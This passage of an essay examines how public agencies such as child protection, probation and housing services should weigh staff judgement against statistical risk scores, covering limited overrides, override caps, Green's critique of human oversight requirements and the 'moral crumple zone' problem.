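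How much of this a person is owed should depend on what is at stake. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will commit murder. Even a rule that used every available fact about the newborn would be far too uncertain to justify that harm. They propose that nobody should use a data-driven rule to inflict serious harm on a person without enough confidence, given the severity of the harm, that the person is not an exception to the rule. They would allow a machine, or a person with a machine's help, to meet this standard, so their proposal supports careful decisions more than it supports human ones.

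Child protection raises a difficulty that lending does not. A parent can fairly ask to be judged as someone who might act differently from similar parents, but if the worker agrees and is wrong, the child suffers, and the child also has a claim to be treated as an individual. Binns (2022) also raises the possibility that human judgement will be applied unevenly. A parent who argues fluently and has a lawyer may get much more individual justice than one who is frightened of officials.

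### What never reaches the file

On a home visit, a social worker may notice that a boy stops talking whenever his stepfather comes into the room. She may learn that the mother missed three clinic appointments because the bus route had closed, or find a grandmother listed in the records as estranged cooking dinner. A score built from administrative data may include the missed appointments, but not the reason for them or the other things she observed.

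The cases that Manchanda and colleagues set aside are direct evidence that decision-makers use such facts. The researchers read the hearing records for 100 of them, and the explanation in every one was an error on a form, information from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. For example, two men faced the same class of family assault charge and looked alike in the data, but one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate gave only the first a personal bond, and it is hard to see how a rule that treated the two men alike would have been fairer.

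However, the study does not follow what happened after release, so it shows that magistrates used the extra information but not that their predictions improved. More information can distract as well as inform. Sarbin's college counsellors also had more information than the equation used, but their predictions were no better.

Experienced staff sometimes have knowledge that they cannot put into words or enter in a database. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew. Researchers took them through particular incidents and identified the signs they had been responding to, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite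 of the signs of infection in adults.

This is the best evidence for tacit professional knowledge, and it also shows that such knowledge can be put into words. The researchers turned the nurses' signs into a training programme for new staff, and a hospital could presumably put some of them on a checklist. An agency that wants to use what its workers notice can therefore either give them the last word or ask them what they saw, and asking might help more families.

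Some of what staff know about a case would be lost in recording it. *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025), guidance from the British Association of Social Workers, the profession's UK membership body, reminds staff who use AI to transcribe meetings that a recording misses non-verbal cues. It adds that writing things down helps staff understand a case. Transcription tools can also add errors to the file. According to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026), a social worker told researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, that a tool had recorded suicidal thoughts in a client who had never mentioned any. The social worker caught the mistake because they had been in the conversation, but a risk model that later used the record would have had no way to detect it.

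### Helping as well as predicting

The people at highest risk may not be the ones a service helps most. The benefit of a family support service is the amount by which it lowers a family's risk of losing a child to care. Suppose one group of families has a 60% risk without the service and a 55% risk with it, because the parents' addiction needs treatment that the service cannot offer. Another group has a 30% risk without the service and a 10% risk with it, because these parents mainly need childcare and help with debts. Offering the service to 100 families in the first group would prevent 5 removals, while offering it to 100 in the second would prevent 20. Sorting families by risk would therefore give priority to the group in which the service prevents fewer removals.

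From the start of a case, a good social worker thinks about what would help, so the profession has some reason to say that its judgement addresses the right question. But the example is an argument against ranking by risk, and an agency could accept it without giving staff the last word. The agency could randomly assign the service to some families, measure who gained, and build a rule that predicts benefit. Social workers may not already know who will gain, because nobody sees the same family both with and without the service.

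Staff must also judge what counts as help. Christian Kerr, a lecturer in social work, argues that the profession's decisions are overwhelmingly ethical ones, in which staff balance rights against risks and protection against empowerment. An older man who keeps falling, for example, may prefer the danger of his own stairs to the safety of a care home. Kerr writes in *In defence of human intelligence (and fallibility) in social work* (2023) that such decisions need empathy and attention to context, and that people's emotions and values make human judgement better at them.

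Some of the ethical questions are not the worker's to decide, though. The older man should largely decide for himself whether to take his chances. Whether the council should spend its money on the families in most danger or on those who would gain most is a question of public policy, and a worker who settles it privately, case by case, is making policy in the way Lipsky described. Schauer saw rules mainly as a way to allocate power, and there is a respectable argument for allocating this power to people whom voters can remove.

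### When intuition deserves trust

Much of the case for professional judgement depends on whether experienced staff can judge situations as well as they think they can. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* is unusually useful here because Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who wrote it together, began with opposing views of intuition. Kahneman had spent his career documenting its errors. As a young man he interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and were generally right.

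They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the expert recalls the answer from there. This requires an environment regular enough for its signs to be reliable, and an expert who has learned them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and the fire commander soon finds out whether he read the signs correctly. People who pick shares have neither advantage. An expert's confidence is no guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a mistaken one feels the same.

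Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

Neither man discusses social work, but it is fairly clear how their test applies to a child protection hotline. Some signs are informative, such as a burn that does not fit the parent's explanation, but a telephone report is a much weaker guide to what happens to the child over the next two years. Feedback is worse. A screener who dismisses a report will probably hear nothing if the child is safe, and may also hear nothing if the child is being hurt and nobody calls again. If a court removes the child, no one can observe what would have happened at home. Like the typhoid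 doctor, a worker may even produce the evidence that seems to confirm her judgement. If she suspects a family and keeps visiting, she will find more to write down than she would about a family she left alone, and can easily take the thicker file as proof that she was right. The British studies found workers' forecasts close to chance, as one would expect under these conditions.

Care assessment does better, at least in part, because assessors can check some of their judgements quickly. An assessor who wonders whether a woman can get out of the bath can ask her to show how she would do it, and know within minutes. It takes months to find out whether ten hours of help will keep the woman out of hospital, and the assessor will find out only by going back or being told.

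Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated expertise, and think it is normal. Auditors, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable and much less good at spotting fraud. Skill at one task can make people too confident about another. A social worker may be very good at telling whether a child is frightened now and not much good at telling whether the child will be in care in two years, yet she may make both judgements at once and feel equally sure of them. If they are right, agencies should give a good deal of weight to what staff observe and to their assessment of present need, and much less to their forecasts. Agencies could also improve the forecasts by routinely telling screeners what happened in the cases they dismissed, where this is known.

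The paper also sets conditions for using an algorithm: the right variables, a large body of similar cases, an outcome that can be measured reliably, conditions that are unlikely to change, and enough benefit to justify the cost. Child protection has plenty of cases but no reliable measure of harm, which is why Allegheny County predicts removals instead. So the setting that makes workers' intuitions hard to trust also makes it hard to build a score good enough to replace them.

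### Who answers when AI has shaped the assessment

BASW, the professional body for social workers, tells them in its guidance that accountability for using AI output "ultimately sits with you as the social worker". It says that employers who supply a tool should also provide training and clear guidance, and that a worker who uses one without permission takes on more liability. The amount of checking should match the importance of the task, so a recommendation that AI has drafted from assessment notes needs more scrutiny than the minutes of a routine meeting. The guidance covers generative AI, which produces text, so applying it to risk scores and funding formulas is an inference, though a natural one.

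Kerr had reached the same conclusion two years earlier in BASW's magazine, in a personal article rather than a policy statement. He wrote that if a social worker relies on software's risk assessment and something goes badly wrong, the social worker will answer for it, and neither the regulator nor the courts will accept that the AI was to blame. Unusually, his defence of human judgement starts from human error. He argues that people have to be accountable because they make mistakes, and that they learn by owning them. He does not think the present arrangement is fair. He wants errors that began elsewhere to be traced to their source, and says there is currently no way to hold an AI system's makers to account.

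Other bodies take a similar position. The London borough of Islington notes in its procedures that there is no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care, and directs staff to the regulator's professional standards, which include being accountable for their practice. In the United States, the Moritz Center (2026) at the University of Texas reported on a survey of social workers that produced five priorities for the profession. These include ethical guidance that would preserve professional judgement, and more involvement for social workers in decisions about adopting AI.

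This kind of accountability depends on staff having time to check. Kerr, who complained that computer systems have drawn social workers away from the people they support, predicted that managers would fill any hours AI saved with more assessments. Eileen Munro's 2011 review of child protection in England had criticised a culture of compliance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers, who consulted 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, found some support for Kerr's prediction. One manager wanted to test whether AI could raise the number of home visits from one a day to two. But some workers said the tools had let them stop working at night, and one reported having more time to build relationships with people.

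If a worker will answer for a decision, it seems to follow that she must be able to change it, because it would be unjust to discipline someone for a result they had no power to alter. An agency could avoid this injustice by giving its staff the last word, which is the only remedy the profession tends to mention, or by binding them to the rule and accepting the blame itself when the rule is wrong. It is hard to defend an arrangement in which an official puts her name to a funding level that she knows is too low, has no power to raise it, and then has to explain it to the family.

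## The case for limited overrides, and how to set the limits

Under a third position, that official could raise the funding level, but only in certain cases and in a way that someone else can check. The rule remains the default, and the argument is about which departures to allow.

Supporters of limited overrides can accept that staff depart from good rules too often. They would still allow some overrides, partly because of broken-leg cases and partly because staff who cannot override a rule openly may do it in secret. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes a study by Emily Bosk and Megan Feely of two US states that used the Structured Decision Making risk checklist. In one state, the legislature had made the checklist mandatory, and its result replaced workers' judgement. Some workers there changed their answers to get a score that would lead to the decision they thought right. In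 the other state, workers filled in the checklist and then mostly ignored it. Saxena et al. (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, report something similar from a child welfare case study, in which caseworkers who lacked autonomy could use their discretion only by gaming the algorithm.

A false answer does more damage than an open override, which leaves a record of what the rule recommended, what the worker did and why. When a worker enters a false answer, the record makes it look as if the worker accepted the rule's recommendation. If the agency later checks the rule against outcomes, it will be relying on information that staff made up.

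### When a departure pays

Suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to visit a family, and is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. If staff reverse 100 of its answers at random, they will correct about 20 mistakes and make about 80 new ones, so accuracy will fall from 80% to about 74%.

Staff improve on the rule only if more than half of the decisions they reverse were wrong. If the rule is right in 80% of 1,000 cases and staff reverse 100 decisions, correcting 60 and spoiling 40, accuracy rises to 82%. This standard is demanding. If only 40 of the 100 reversals are right, staff are twice as good as chance at finding the rule's mistakes, but accuracy still falls to 78%. If the rule were right in 95% of cases, staff would have to be ten times as good as chance to keep accuracy from falling.

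This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which few people in child protection would accept. Say that a missed danger is four times as bad as a needless visit, and that the rule recommends dismissing a report. If *p* is the chance that the rule is wrong, a visit avoids an expected harm of 4*p* and adds an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The visit is worth making when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* exceeds 1 in 5. Lowering a case's priority is much harder to justify, because a supervisor who cancels a visit that the rule recommends should be more than 80% sure that the child is safe.

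If missing a child in danger is as bad as making four needless visits, overrides can reduce accuracy and still do good. Suppose supervisors send investigators to 100 families whom the rule would have dismissed, and 30 of the children are in danger. Accuracy falls to 76%, but finding those 30 children justifies up to 120 needless visits, and the supervisors made 70.

The four-to-one ratio is a value judgement, and there is a good case for the agency to make it once instead of leaving it to each worker. If the agency has already used that ratio to set the rule's cut-off, a screener who adds a visit just to be safe is counting the same caution twice. To justify the visit, she needs a fact that the rule did not take into account. She needs stronger grounds when investigators are fully booked, because the extra visit makes another family wait, which may harm them.

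### Lists of permitted grounds

South Australia's child protection service uses a version of Structured Decision Making that combines several limits on overrides. According to NCCD (2021), the American organisation that publishes the tool, a family that scores 5 or more points is rated high risk. Four facts lead to the same rating whatever the score: sexual abuse by someone who may still have access to the child, a non-accidental injury to a child under three, any severe non-accidental injury, and the death of a child through a parent's abuse or neglect. The list prevents a low score from outweighing a fact that nearly everyone would treat as decisive.

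No list can include the rare facts nobody thought of, so the form also has a box for a discretionary override. The worker can use it to raise the family's level by one, with a written reason and a supervisor's approval.

A badly chosen ground for overrides can also do more harm than free judgement. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under supervision by US federal probation officers. Officers score each person on 15 factors, and the total puts the person in one of four risk levels. At the time, officers could change the level on a few listed grounds, such as a conviction for a sex offence or severe mental illness, or for other reasons if they wrote a full justification. A supervisor had to approve every request, and official policy was that overrides should be rare. Officers overrode 10.6% of the results, nearly always to a higher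 level.

The researchers measured how well the levels predicted rearrest within two years. Their score is roughly the chance that someone who was rearrested had a higher level than someone who was not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Among people with overrides, the original levels scored 0.67 and the new ones 0.56. Discretionary overrides lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.63. Overrides on the listed ground for sex offences lowered it from 0.66 to 0.51, because officers moved about 93% of these people to the top level, whatever else they knew about them.

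The drop does not prove that the sex offence overrides were wrong. Officers may have been guarding against a rare but very serious crime, and the study counted all new felonies and misdemeanours alike. Closer supervision may also have prevented some offences. Cohen and colleagues reject that explanation because the rearrest rate for people with overrides was 15.0% whether they were grouped by their old levels or their new ones, but the two totals have to match because they cover the same people. Still, the service was giving people with sex offence overrides its closest supervision, although only 13.6% of them were rearrested, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample. The service has since changed its policy so that officers complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a level.

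The San Luis Obispo County Probation Department in California wrote its list more carefully. Its *Probation Department Policy/Procedure Manual* (2019) lets officers cite an offence serious enough to cause substantial concern, but they can't use this ground for whole categories such as sex offences. The officer has to point to something about the particular person's crime. That takes longer than applying a category, and two officers may disagree about what is serious enough.

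### Reasons and signatures

Requiring staff to record their reasons for an override discourages casual overrides and gives the agency information it can learn from. Ohio's child welfare software, SACWIS, lets staff tick reasons and type an explanation of up to 2,000 characters. The ticked reasons are easy to count, but the typed explanations are more informative.

In the federal probation study, more than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides were already included in the score. The most common was substance abuse, which officers cited in about a quarter of cases. An officer who raises a person's level because of drug use that has already raised the score may be counting it twice. Or the officer may know something that the score is too crude to reflect, such as an overdose last week. On a better form, officers would state which fact the score leaves out, or why a fact it includes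 matters more than usual in this case.

Staff can answer such a question only if they know what goes into the score. In interviews summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, hotline screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to find out. An agency that wants staff to override only on new information therefore has to tell them what the rule already uses.

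Supervisor approval adds a second opinion and makes it harder for a worker to do favours. In San Luis Obispo County, the probation officer emails a justification and a proposed level. A supervisor who refuses has to reply with reasons, which should help officers learn what counts as a good case. But the supervisor usually knows only what the officer has written. Supervisors also approved all the federal overrides, which still made the levels worse at predicting rearrest, although supervisors may have turned down weaker requests.

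San Luis Obispo also allows temporary overrides, which last at most 90 days while the officer deals with a particular problem or gathers more information. An expiry date is useful when an override is based on something that may change, such as a violent partner moving in. Without an expiry date, a family could remain "high risk" long after the partner has left.

### Upward-only overrides

In South Australia, workers can use the discretionary override only to raise a family's risk level. The four-to-one arithmetic partly supports this limit, since a worker needs much stronger evidence to lower a case's priority than to raise it. The limit also protects workers from pressure by a persuasive or frightening parent, and removes the temptation to reduce a heavy caseload by lowering families' risk levels.

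Allowing only upward overrides harms families whom the checklist wrongly ranks as dangerous. UConn Today quotes Feely on a parent who takes antidepressants and has an autistic child, and whose checklist answers add up to a family at risk. The parent cannot change the child's autism and would be foolish to stop the medication. A caseworker who can see that the child is thriving still cannot lower the family's risk rating.

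Staff seldom lower risk levels even when they are allowed to. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, a study of 597 young people in Quebec's justice system, found that staff overrode the tool in 32.5% of cases and raised the risk level in 30.3%, with no improvement in prediction. In another Canadian study, however, cited by Cohen and colleagues, staff lowered the level for 144 people and raised it for 93, and the predictions got worse. But if most overrides go upward anyway, a ban on downward ones prevents few mistakes, and it may rule out more corrections than the mistakes it prevents.

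Upward overrides also use up staff time. The federal tool put 8.5% of people, or about 22,000, in its highest level. Overrides raised that number to about 39,000. Either officers had to supervise many more people closely, or close supervision became less intensive.

### Caps and second decision-makers

A cap limits how often staff may override. According to Cohen and colleagues, developers of risk assessment tools have suggested that staff override at most 10% of results, and perhaps only 2% or 3%, but nobody has worked out an ideal rate. An agency could turn these recommendations into a hard limit.

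A cap is meant to stop exceptions from replacing the rule. The R Street Institute's *Why the 'Culture' of Juvenile Justice Needs to Change* cites an investigation of youth detention in California that found officers in four counties recommended detention in at least 60% of the cases where the tool recommended release. For overrides at that rate to improve accuracy, more than half of them would have to correct an error, so the tool would have to be wrong in more than 30% of its release recommendations. Similarly, Allegheny County's staff rejected 39% of the automatic investigations their tool recommended in its first years, which could have improved accuracy only if about a fifth or more of all those recommendations were mistaken. An error rate that high is quite possible, because most tools are much less reliable about individual families than about groups.

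The right cap therefore depends on how often the rule is wrong. If a rule is wrong in 20% of cases, a 3% cap would leave at least 17 of every 100 decisions wrong, however good the staff were. If a rule is wrong in 2% of cases, a 10% cap would allow many bad overrides.

Another way to limit overrides is to let frontline staff propose an exception and have someone else decide. At Rochford District Council in England, an officer who thinks an applicant for social housing deserves an exception writes a report with the facts and reasons. The council's *Exercising Discretion when making an Allocation Decision* gives the decision to one of two senior officers, who may depart from the policy only on the applicant's priority band, the number of bedrooms, nominations, or local connection. A senior officer who agrees must sign the report and explain why. Because two people see all the requests, similar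 requests are more likely to be treated alike. Australian aged care also has a referral route, although assessors cannot change the result.

Referral works best when a decision can wait. A housing applicant may lose little by waiting a few days for a senior officer, but child protection hotline staff may have to act the same afternoon. The senior officer also hasn't met the applicant, and will miss anything the first officer noticed but did not write down.

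### How to spend a limited number of overrides

Under a cap, a worker who has five overrides for the year and meets a deserving family in January has to consider whether more deserving families will come later. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out mathematically how such a worker should decide.

In each period of the model, one place becomes available and two households need it. The default gives it to the worse-off household. The worker can see how much each household would benefit and may give the place to the better-off one instead, but has only *K* overrides for *T* periods. The gain from an override, Δ, is how much more the better-off household would benefit than the worse-off one. If the worse-off household would benefit more, the worker has no reason to override, and Δ is zero. This happens half the time, because the two households' benefits are independent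 draws from the same distribution.

An unused override has value because it may bring a larger gain later. Let *V*(τ, *k*) be the total welfare the worker can expect with τ periods left and *k* overrides in hand. Using one now leaves *k* − 1 for the next τ − 1 periods, which reduces expected future welfare by *V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1). The best policy is to override whenever the gain Δ is at least that large. This threshold falls as time runs out and is lower for a worker who has more overrides left.

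The simplest case has two periods and one override. Suppose overriding would bring a gain half the time, and these gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small gains are common and larger ones increasingly rare. In the second period, the worker has nothing left to save the override for, so they use it for any gain. An override saved for the second period is therefore worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 on average. In the first period, the worker should override only if the gain is at least 0.5, which has a probability of ½ × *e*^(−0.5), or about 30%.

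If all the benefits double, a saved override is worth twice as much, so the threshold rises to 1. The gains in the first period also double, so the chance that one of them reaches the threshold is still about 30%. The same is true for any number of periods and overrides, because multiplying every gain by a constant multiplies the value of waiting by the same constant. Adding a fixed amount to every household's benefit also makes no difference, because it cancels out when the worker compares the two households.

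The chance of using the override early depends on how the gains are spread between ordinary and exceptional cases. Pokharel and colleagues compared two distributions with the same average benefit. In the one with fewer extreme values, the threshold for using the override immediately was 0.37, and the worker did so 33% of the time. In the one with more, the threshold was 0.58, and the worker used the override immediately 28% of the time. A gain of 0.5 would thus justify an immediate override in the first setting but not in the second. Workers should save their overrides when a few could prevent a disaster and most would do only a little good, but they have less reason to wait when the gains are similar.

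A manager therefore cannot tell how much good overrides are doing just by counting them. A team that has used few of its overrides by June may be neglecting its clients, or it may be sensibly saving the rest for emergencies.

In the model's two-period example, a worker with no cap could expect a total gain of 1. With one override and perfect timing, the expected gain is about 0.8, so the cap loses about a fifth of the benefit. An agency would accept this loss only if it doubted that staff could recognise a real gain, but in the model they always can. The model also counts every transfer to a household that would benefit more as an improvement, although anyone who believes that the neediest should come first would regard many of those overrides as mistakes.

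### Homeless services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more intensive help. The caseworkers had no official formula, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice with decision trees at most four questions deep, using 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override whenever it differed from the trees' prediction, which happened in 21.3% of cases.

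Caseworkers adjusted their decisions to the places available. They sometimes sent a household to a shelter when the trees predicted transitional housing, but the odds of this were 19% lower when 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of the opposite override were 10% higher, though this could easily be chance. Both results fit the model, in which an override has a smaller downside when there is more room. Overrides were also more common on Mondays than later in the week, and more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most other months.

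The model predicts that caseworkers will use overrides early when gains are fairly similar, but the researchers caution against reading the early use they observe that way. Fewer staff work at weekends, and the households that wait until Monday may be worse off than the usual weekday cases. The researchers add that the link with vacancies would also appear if discretion responded to scarcity without anyone rationing overrides over time. And because there is no record of the caseworkers' real routine, nobody can tell how many of the apparent overrides are errors in the trees.

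The last problem may be serious, because a more complex statistical model predicted the placements far better than the trees did. The researchers find this reassuring, since it suggests that departures from the trees followed consistent patterns. But it could also mean that many of the departures were part of a routine too complicated for four questions to capture, rather than exceptions. Also, no one in St. Louis was limited to a fixed number of overrides. The records are useful evidence that caseworkers respond to vacancies, but weak evidence of how they would behave under a cap.

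### Boilerplate and empty budgets

Staff who have to justify every override may learn which phrases win approval and paste them in. Those reasons explain nothing but still take time to enter, so staff who are short of time may follow the rule to avoid the form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking for a documented reason for agreeing with the recommendation as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Asking for reasons both ways would make the two choices equally laborious, but it would also produce a lot more boilerplate at a busy hotline, so the audit alone seems better.

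Many of the federal probation officers wrote long accounts of a person's mental illness when they could have ticked the listed ground for it. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers felt a tick box took away their professional autonomy. These accounts were evidently not pasted phrases, yet the overrides still did not improve prediction. A supervisor who checks only whether the reason is detailed and sincere will miss this more important fault, so the agency also needs to group past overrides by reason and count how often each kind was right. If overrides on one ground fall well short of the break-even rate, the agency can remove that ground. If they nearly always succeed, it can add the fact they rely on to the rule.

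A more dangerous flaw of a cap is that staff may use up their overrides before an urgent case arrives. In the two-period example, even a worker who follows the best possible policy has a 15% chance of using the only override and then meeting a second household that would gain from one. The agency may be able to accept this when the household misses out on a slightly better flat, but clearly not when a child's safety is at stake. Staff who know this may hoard their overrides or go back to changing the answers on the form.

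Agencies can reduce this risk by issuing new overrides every month or by exempting the gravest cases from the cap. South Australia's four conditions would be a reasonable start for those exemptions. Agencies could also use the cap as a signal for review. Once a team had overridden 10% of its cases, it could keep overriding, but a manager would have to read a sample and find out whether the staff or the rule was at fault. In the four California counties, a hard limit would have made officers recommend release more often without anyone checking whether the tool's release recommendations were right.

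## The case against relying on individual staff to correct the system

A manager who reads a sample of overrides may find that the tool, not the staff, is at fault. Under the fourth position, the agency should have found this out before giving anyone the tool. The other three positions differ on how much power the individual worker should have. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments have put the safeguard in the wrong place.

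Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and tool manuals on how people should supervise government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen rely on staff discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. All rest on the assumption that a person who can overrule an algorithm will catch its mistakes. Green thinks the evidence is against this, and draws two conclusions, which need different kinds of support. The first is that requiring oversight that does not work makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. The second is that it shifts the blame for any harm from the officials who chose the system to the staff who use it.

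### Whether staff can do the checking

The claim that staff cannot supervise an algorithm is about behaviour, so the best evidence would compare real workers' decisions with and without the tool. Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments, in which people often followed an algorithm's bad advice and rejected its good advice. Explanations of the algorithm sometimes made them trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. He also cites some fieldwork, including a finding that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

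Green also gives a reason to expect staff to fail at correcting an algorithm. An agency usually adopts one because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its errors, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies that fits this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them lowered performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it when it was not.

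Requiring staff who use a score to outperform both staff alone and the score alone is a strict standard. Suppose staff alone get 70 of 100 cases right, the score alone gets 80, and staff using the score get 75. The combination does worse than the score alone, but five more families receive the right decision than before the agency bought the score. This result favours an advisory score over no score, but a binding rule over an advisory score.

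Some of the evidence against Green comes from child protection. He acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County that found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe another study there, which found that following the score alone would have produced racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias by overriding the score. Green's claim is therefore too broad as a general statement about people. It works better as the burden of proof he sets in his recommendations, where an agency should assume that oversight will fail until it has evidence that its own staff can do it.

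### Whether the promise of oversight protects bad systems

Green's claim about legitimacy concerns what officials would have done if they could not point to human oversight. A good test would compare agencies that could point to it with similar agencies that could not, and see which adopted worse tools. Green relies instead on the reasons officials and judges gave.

Green's best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about the score's errors and biases and about defendants' right to due process, and it relied on judges' discretion to deal with both. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court's original worries return.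 Discretion was clearly part of the court's reason for allowing COMPAS, though the court might have found another reason.

Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff would review. A good advisory tool could fit both descriptions, but staff review is a defence only if the agency knows that its reviewers catch mistakes. Allegheny County also cited its workers' discretion as a reason to expect few harmful side effects, and it had better grounds for doing so because there was evidence that its staff corrected errors.

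Lawmakers still rely heavily on the power to override. The European Union's AI Act requires that someone be able to overrule a high-risk system, although the EU has postponed this duty to December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Green objects that staff in most high-stakes public services already have this power.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. That person then protects the technology, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling and absorbing the force of a crash.

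Elish's first case study is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. But the designers had left the operators to guess at the water level, and managers had kept the plant running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish argues that their share of the blame was much larger than their share of the control.

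Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for shoplifting from a watch store. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to the store's security video. The software's suppliers blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The investigation does seem to have been poor. Williams's lawyers say in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) that a basic check would have shown he was driving home from work, outside the city, at the time of the theft.

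However, the department's leaders had chosen the software, and the chief himself said it was wrong 96% of the time. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no facial recognition policy when police ran the search, and had not trained officers in the risks. It had a policy by the time of the arrest. The ACLU of Maryland quotes a directive, in force from September 2019, under which a match was only a lead and officers had to investigate further. Police arrested the wrong man even though the directive required this human check.

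Saxena and Guha spent two years studying a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, where caseworkers had to score each foster child on 104 items. An algorithm used the scores to recommend services, a type of foster home and a rate of pay for the foster parents. The caseworkers had lost much of their say over the result, but they still had to take responsibility when families did badly. The algorithm also lowered the pay as a child's behaviour improved, so foster parents who helped a child recover earned less. No single override could fix this, because only the officials who set the pay rules could change them.

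Elish chose well-publicised accidents and relied on news coverage and official reports, so her cases show how blame can shift but not how often it does. She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Sometimes nobody takes the blame. Kersing (2026) found that data-driven tools in Rotterdam's welfare services obscured who was accountable.

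Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility disappears because of how an institution is designed, and that this is avoidable. In Detroit, the officers faced discipline, but the city paid $300,000 to Williams, who had been wrongfully accused of shoplifting (Insurance Journal, *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting*, 2024). To find out how common such problems are, researchers would need records of who faced discipline and who paid across many failures.

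### Justifying and testing the system first

Green's alternative has two stages. The agency first writes a report to justify using the algorithm at all. The agency must consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. A speeding fine needs little judgement, so a reliable system could decide almost alone. Where a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. They should also decide without it in mixed cases, such as a reliable score for a decision that needs judgement, unless tests show they do better with the algorithm's help.

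Those tests have to cover the staff and the algorithm together, which none of the 41 policies required. Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 shows why. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who reacted wrongly. The plane crashed within about four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had worked as certified, because the certification covered only the software and rested on the assumption that a pilot with enough warning could take over.

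*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in employment services that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for picking the most effective job programme for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored it, a problem that testing the tool's predictions alone would never have revealed. Liu and colleagues would judge such tools by their effect on decisions and on people's lives, compared with what the agency would otherwise have done.

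Green would have the agency start with laboratory tests on members of the public, then test practitioners, and adopt the algorithm only if the results were good. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. In the second stage, the agency would publish its report and need approval from the public or an elected body. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. If the system later does harm, people can ask why the agency adopted it. Staff would still be accountable for their own conduct, but less so if the agency had given them a task nobody had shown they could do.

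This arrangement also has weaknesses. The agency that writes the report usually wants the tool, and small jurisdictions that buy one from a vendor may lack the staff to run a trial. Green would presumably say that those jurisdictions should not use the tool. Elected councillors may also approve a harmful system if it mostly affects people with little political influence. In welfare fraud detection, protecting public money conflicts with claimants' dignity, and The Loop's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* argues that "no dataset can tell us how to rank these values". A public vote is a better way to rank them than a programmer's choice of threshold, but claimants may still lose the vote.

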